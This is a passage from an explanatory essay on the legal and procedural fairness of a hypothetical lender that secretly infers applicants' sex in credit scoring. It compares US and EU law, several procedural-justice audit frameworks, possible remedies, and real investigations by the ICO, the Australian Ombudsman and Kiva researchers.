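In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights. For Ana, a proper explanation would presumably be that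 the lender took her for a woman and would otherwise have refused her.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems. It applies if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Ana could invoke it even though she was approved, if she thought the inference violated her privacy. The Act as passed in 2024 set this right to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on such high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, and the right has little practical use until those rules apply.

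Someone denied a legally required explanation is not automatically entitled to compensation. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, and a man offended by its guess about him claimed €1,000, although it had not passed the guess on. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR was not enough for compensation and that he had to prove he had suffered damage, though it did not have to be serious. The rule resembles *Carey*, except that *Carey* allows a nominal dollar without proof of damage.

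### What Ana and Ben could claim

Both count as applicants under American law because the CFPB's definition includes anyone who has requested or received credit. But Ana would struggle to show that the lender treated her less favourably than anyone else. Even if she could argue that the secret inference was unfavourable treatment, a federal court might dismiss her case for lack of a concrete injury, as in *TransUnion*.

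Ben has a real claim, but his compensation may depend on which comparison a court makes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court tested for discrimination by asking whether the decision would change if the person's sex were different. If Ben were a woman, he would have 615 points and a loan, so the lender discriminated against him. In *Lesage*, the Court asked what would have happened if the university had ignored race. If the lender had ignored sex, Ben would have had 595 points and no loan. He might therefore prove discrimination and still get no compensation for the refusal.

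The lender's repayment records would probably not excuse it. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal even though the generalisation was true, because the law protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. *Manhart* was also an employment case, but Ben could make the same argument about men who repay their loans.

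If Ben won, a court could order the lender to stop, but the lender could obey by dropping the 20 points for everybody, which would not get Ben a loan. The credit act also allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, and an appeals court has held that applicants can get them without proving a loss.

Ben's position is stronger in Europe. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered a case in which a credit company had refused a man a loan to buy building materials. The company's scoring system gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers, and he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It had not looked at his own payment history, which was clean. The tribunal found direct discrimination and prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine.

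European courts may also award more than a token sum to someone who would have lost anyway. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a man applied for a job that an employer had advertised only to women. The Court of Justice held that countries could cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, but could not reduce it to nothing.

| | United States | European Union |
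|---|---|---|
| Ana | Probably no claim | An explanation and human review, and compensation only if she proves damage |
| Ben | An order to stop the practice and perhaps punitive damages, but compensation for the refusal is doubtful | A finding of direct discrimination, an order to stop and probably some compensation |

An authority could also act without either of them. An American regulator could enforce the rule against using sex in scoring, and a European data-protection authority could investigate and fine the lender. This matters because Ana is unlikely to complain about a guess she doesn't know about.

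### Legal injury and moral wrong

These cases give some support to the idea that a person can be wronged without being harmed. Judges have repeatedly accepted that someone can have a legitimate grievance about an unfair process even if a fair one would have led to the same result. They have also found workable ways to recognise that grievance, such as a declaration or nominal damages of one dollar.

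The law gives much less support to the idea that a process can wrong people who benefit from it. In the discrimination cases, the successful claims came from people whom a rule put at a disadvantage, whereas Helen's applicants are better off because of her prejudice. Data-protection law does give rights to people who got what they wanted, but a harm theorist can easily explain why. People often can't tell whether a decision harmed them until they see how an organisation made it, so a right that required them to prove harm first would be of little use.

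The lender may still have wronged Ana even though she has no American claim. Courts refuse to hear some complaints for reasons unrelated to their merits. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court interpreted the constitutional limits on what federal judges may decide. Few people would conclude from that ruling that the agency did nothing wrong to the 6,332 people it falsely listed as possible criminals.

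The law can also forbid a practice without implying that the practice wrongs everyone it affects. A ban on using sex in credit scores protects Ben, is easy to enforce, and spares regulators from judging each lender's statistics. Any of these reasons could justify applying the ban to Ana's loan, even if using sex in her score doesn't wrong her.

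## Evaluating one system by procedural justice, step by step

The law doesn't settle whether the lender wronged Ana, so finding out requires examining what the lender does. Suppose an independent auditor has access to the lender's model, records and staff.

### What to examine

The auditor has to decide where the procedure begins and ends. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) divides automated decisions into a prediction step and a decision step. In Ana's case, the prediction is her score, and the decision is to approve everyone who reaches 600. The paper's standard for predictions, error fairness, is that errors should not vary systematically with people's characteristics. Ana's score could meet this standard if the 20 points are accurate, but the lender's scoring as a whole would not, because it underestimates women whose data look like men's.

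This standard leaves out what the lender tells applicants and what happens if someone disputes a guess. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats such things as part of the procedure. In its example, a hiring system that recommends equal shares of each group still has a procedural problem because applicants have no way to correct its results. The wider view suits this audit because much of Ana's complaint concerns things outside the model. On this view, the procedure includes everything from collecting her shopping times to storing the guess after the decision, along with notice, review and appeal.

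The people affected include Ana, Ben, women whom the system mistakes for men, and other borrowers, who may pay more if the lender misjudges risk. The natural baseline is the same lender without the inference, because the dispute is about the inference. Compared with that baseline, Ana is better off and Ben is no worse off.

A flip test shows that the guess about Ana's sex decided her case. The auditor has to run the test on approvals as well as refusals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that can check each hiring decision as the employer makes it and send suspicious ones to a person before a rejection becomes final. This uses reviewers' time sensibly if the aim is to protect rejected candidates, but no reviewer would see a case like Ana's, because she was approved.

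### Leventhal's six rules

The auditor can test consistency by submitting the same application months apart, and by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in details such as phone settings. The lender fails if it refuses a woman with Ana's finances because her data look like a man's. Whatever one thinks of treating men and women differently, this is inconsistent by the lender's own standard, because it regards women with these finances as good risks. If the system recognises 90% of women as women, one woman in ten misses out on the points.

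Bias suppression concerns the people who set the rule. Records showing that analysts with no stake in the result derived the 20 points from repayment data would support a pass. Messages in which the marketing team asks for whatever number would bring in more female customers would show a failure.

Accuracy is the easiest rule to test with figures. The lender assumes that women who start at 590 repay as often as men who start at 610, and it has lent to both, so it can compare them. If 6% of each group default, the adjustment is about right, but if 9% of the women and 6% of the men default, it is too large. The lender also needs to know how often its guesses about sex are correct, which it can't learn without asking some applicants.

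To test correctability, the auditor can enter applications that the system misreads and see whether an applicant could discover the mistake and get it corrected. Ana's lender fails because applicants don't know there is a guess to dispute. Adding an appeals desk would only partly fix this. A man who gets 20 points by mistake has no reason to appeal, so the lender itself has to look for errors in applicants' favour.

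Evidence of representativeness would include minutes showing that a panel of borrowers discussed the inference and that their views changed something, but not a presentation to borrowers after the launch. Ana's lender kept the practice secret from applicants, so they had no part in shaping it.

To judge ethicality, the auditor has to say which moral standards apply. The evidence on openness is fairly clear, because the lender secretly guesses something it could have asked about. People disagree about whether using someone's sex as evidence is wrong in itself, and more evidence about the lender won't settle that. A careful auditor would record a fail for secrecy and leave undecided whether the use of sex is wrong.

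Adding these results into a total would be a mistake, because different faults hurt different people. The inconsistency mostly hurts women whom the system misreads, while the secrecy affects everyone who applies, including Ana.

### Disclosure, consent and correction

The auditor next asks whether Ana knew about the inference, agreed to it and could change it. The answer to all three questions is no. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has dealt with a similar practice in recruitment. According to its *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, some tools used candidates' predicted or inferred gender, ethnicity or age to search for people who might make a workforce more diverse. A woman could therefore come to a recruiter's attention because software had guessed her sex.

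Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* quotes the ICO as saying that providers often made such guesses from a person's name and added them to the information they already held. According to Tech Monitor, the ICO carried out the audits between August 2023 and May 2024 and found that this often happened without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. The ICO (2024) told the providers to collect accurate information from candidates instead. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026) reports that the guesses were not accurate enough even for monitoring bias.

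The ICO's instruction did not depend on whether a guess had hurt the candidate. This shows that an auditor can find fault with a secret inference without first working out whom it harmed. It doesn't prove that the candidates who gained were wronged, because the regulator was applying data-protection law.

### Weighing the faults against the loan

Ana's loan is a large benefit, but it can help justify only the faults that were needed to produce it. She would not have got the loan if the lender had ignored her sex, but she would still have got it if the lender had asked for her sex on the form, so the secrecy did not help her. The loan may therefore outweigh whatever is wrong with using her sex, but it does little to justify not telling her.

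The lender could reply that some women might refuse to answer the question or distrust it, and that a few would lose loans as a result. That is a reason to word the question carefully, but it would justify secrecy only if the losses were large and the lender had evidence of them.

### Two other schemes

Lee and colleagues designed a framework for algorithmic decisions with two main parts, transparency and control. Transparency means that people know the standards and can see whether those standards are valid, that the information used reflects their concerns, and that they get an explanation of the result. Control means that people can influence the evidence and rules (process control) and can appeal or change the result (outcome control). At every stage, the decision-maker should also show consistency, competence and benevolence, and let people express their views.

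Ana's lender fails on most of this. The hardest part to judge is whether its standard is valid. Lee and colleagues say that people see a standard as invalid if it rests on unsound reasoning or unfounded presumptions, and the 20 points may be based on good evidence. But Lee and colleagues also say that race would be an invalid standard for deciding who gets a loan, and they make no exception for cases where race predicts repayment. Sex is presumably similar.

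Lee and colleagues' framework also differs from Leventhal's rules on accuracy. It defines competence as the perception that the decision-maker is qualified. A lender that took its 20 points from faulty records could do well on competence by explaining itself confidently, but an auditor who compared loan defaults would fail it on accuracy.

Jin and colleagues propose three questions about language models that tailor answers to an inferred background, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

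- **Consequences:** does the tailored answer do more good than an untailored one, for whom, and over what period?
- **Duties:** does using the trait break a law or regulation?
- **Agreement:** would people accept the practice after a community-wide discussion, and do users know about it and have a chance to consent?

The question about duties is narrower than the philosophy behind it, since people can owe each other things that no law requires. Jin and colleagues do add that if a system stores the inferred trait, designers must consider who could use it later. The question about consent seems too broad. Jin and colleagues think a user who writes "color" benefits when a model tailors its answer about football accordingly, yet nobody asks the user's permission first. Whether consent is needed presumably depends on the trait and the stakes.

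| Test | Verdict on Ana's approval | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Error fairness | Pass for her own score | Whether the 20 points are accurate |
| Leventhal's rules | Fail on correctability and representativeness | She could not see or influence the guess |
| Lee and colleagues | Fail on transparency and control | The lender told her nothing |
| Jin and colleagues: consequences | Pass | She gains and Ben loses nothing |
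| Jin and colleagues: duties | Probably fail in the United States | Credit rules forbid scoring by sex |
| Jin and colleagues: agreement | Fail | The lender never asked her |

Jin and colleagues give no rule for combining their three answers, and recommend discussing each kind of case separately. But their suggested workflow for developers requires a single answer about whether the tailoring is ethical. If it is not, developers should remove it, for example by disguising the user's identity or making the model unable to infer it. In Ana's case, the system failed two questions, and removing the tailoring for that reason would mean refusing her the loan.

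### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the application form discloses the inference and the 20 points but offers no choice. The lender now makes its standards clear and informs its users, but it still fails on control and consent. Ana's complaint is weaker because she can take her application elsewhere, but she can still object that the lender had no need to guess.

If Ana tells the lender she is a woman and asks it to take that into account, she has no complaint about secrecy or consent, and it would be odd for her to object to the use of her sex. Her request does not change the rules on credit scoring, though, and Ben can object as much as before. An auditor who gave one verdict on the whole system would miss this difference between Ana and Ben.

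If the system mistakes Ana for a man, the lender refuses her with 590 points. She is no worse off than if the system had made no guess, but it has treated her worse than its own policy calls for, and she has a strong claim to a correction. If the system mistakes a man with Ana's finances for a woman, he gets 610 points and a loan that the evidence does not support. He may be pleased at first and later be unable to repay it. The answer to Jin and colleagues' question about consequences would then be different over two years than on the day of the approval.

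Now suppose the lender has money for only one more loan, drops the cut-off, and gives the loan to whoever has the higher score. Without the inference, Ben would get it, by 595 to 590. With the inference, Ana gets it, by 610 to 595. Ben is now worse off on the baseline that previously showed no harm to him, because Ana's gain is his loss. But if women with 590 repay as often as men with 610, the loan has still gone to the better risk. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* allows that ranking applicants by predicted repayment can be a just way to distribute a limited number of loans. Ana still has the same complaint about the secret guess.

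Finally, suppose a hospital infers an unconscious patient's sex from her records and adjusts the dose of a drug, which saves her life. The staff do not wrong her, because they could not ask her and almost anyone would agree to this, though they should probably tell her afterwards. If she were awake and could answer in five seconds, they should still treat her, but the benefit would not be a reason to skip the question. Lee and colleagues' framework has no element for the size of the benefit, so the hospital could score about the same as the lender. Jin and colleagues ask about consequences, which easily distinguishes the two cases.

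### Remedies and their side effects

| Remedy | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inference | 590, refused | 595, refused |
| Give everyone 20 points | 610, approved | 615, approved |
| Disclose the inference | 610, approved | 595, refused |
| Let applicants opt in | 610, approved if she opts in | 595, refused |
| Human review near the cut-off | Depends on her other evidence | Depends on his other evidence |

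If the lender removes the inference, it no longer guesses Ana's sex, but she loses her loan. If her complaint is that nobody asked her, she would probably reject this remedy. It makes more sense for someone who thinks a lender should never use a person's sex, or who worries about what the lender might do with the stored guess.

If the lender uses a language model, telling it to ignore an applicant's identity is also not enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested three models with 18 stated identities, such as "senior citizen". Telling the models not to use the identity had uneven effects, and on a test of whether they refused dangerous requests, it increased the differences between identities by 32% on average. A separate step that removed irrelevant identity details before the model answered reduced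 the differences by 77% on average across four tests.

That step looks for explicit statements, so it would miss shopping times. It also keeps any detail that the question requires, and people who disagree about Ana's loan disagree about whether her sex is such a detail. The tests mostly used questions whose correct answer was the same for everyone, so they do not show what would be lost by removing details in lending.

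Giving everyone 20 points is the same as lowering the cut-off to 580 and ignoring sex. Ben gets his loan, but the lender also lends to men who, according to its records, are riskier than anyone it approves now. It may respond by raising the cut-off. If it required 615 points after the addition, Ben would get a loan and Ana would not.

Disclosure lets Ana decide whether to apply, and she still gets the loan if she does. But if the lender lists the signals it uses, some men will copy them. If it says only that it infers sex, applicants can correct a wrong guess but can't check how the system made it.

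With an opt-in, the lender asks for applicants' sex and adds points only for women who choose to answer. This replaces the guess with the applicant's own answer, as the ICO wanted in recruitment. But women gain by answering and men don't, so a blank answer suggests that the applicant is a man. The lender would also have to switch off the old inference, or it would still guess the sex of applicants who leave the question blank.

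Human review works best where the guess would change the decision. That includes Ana and Ben but not Clara, who qualifies either way. A reviewer could ask Ana and Ben for a year of bank statements. If Ana's showed steady saving, she could get the loan on her own record, which would answer the complaint that the lender judged her by other women's repayments. Ben would get the same chance. Review is slow, though, and two reviewers may disagree about the same statements. A reviewer who can see the score of 610 may just go along with it, so the lender should leave the guess and the points out of the file.

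### Evaluations of real systems

Researchers often apply procedural tests to models they have built themselves. Popoola and Sheppard, for example, trained their own models on American mortgage records from 2024, so their results do not describe any lender's procedure.

Public investigators can examine a system in use. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman did so in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025), a report on software that cancelled job seekers' income support. It considered whether the agencies had acted lawfully and what safeguards they had to keep future decisions "lawful, fair and reasonable". *AUSTRALIA* (International Ombudsman Institute, 2025) describes the cancellations as automatic decisions made without considering the job seeker's circumstances. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance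 Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found cancelling payments under the relevant section of the law unlawful.

A follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies corrected the cancellations and how they oversaw decisions by employment service providers. These investigations treated safeguards, correction and oversight as part of the procedure, which supports drawing its boundaries widely. But the people whose payments stopped had lost money, and investigators who start from such losses have little reason to examine payments that the software continued for bad reasons.

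A study of Kiva, an American nonprofit, is closer to Ana's case because it concerns loans. Kiva's website lets individuals lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world, and its software recommends loans to these lenders. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees considered how to make search results and personalised emails fair, and what would show that they had succeeded.

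On procedure, they disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One compared actively promoting certain loans to "playing God" and preferred to give lenders tools to choose for themselves. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market might rotate its stalls. Personalised recommendations might keep lenders coming back, which would help borrowers, but they might also trap lenders in an "echo chamber". One employee proposed letting each lender decide whether to search for loans or have Kiva choose.

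The researchers turned these concerns into indicators Kiva could monitor. For procedural justice, they proposed tracking loan characteristics such as the time left to raise the money, the share of users who search instead of relying on recommendations, and what users think of the algorithms. They set no pass mark because they meant the indicators to start discussions among staff. Although the workshops had also covered process, when employees had to choose three indicators of fairness, the most popular measured results: how many lenders became repeat users and how often loans that were nearly funded or about to expire ended up funded.

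No borrowers or lenders took part, and when the employees discussed autonomy, they mainly meant the lenders'. Yet Kiva lets lenders filter loans by the borrower's gender, so a woman may get her loan because a lender wanted to help a woman. Unlike Ana's lender, Kiva offers this choice openly. The study does not report whether borrowers know about the filter or mind benefiting from it.

Ana's lender could monitor its procedure in a similar way by tracking how often its guesses about sex are wrong, how many applicants opt in, and how often a review changes an approval or a refusal. Someone would still have to decide how many wrong guesses are too many.
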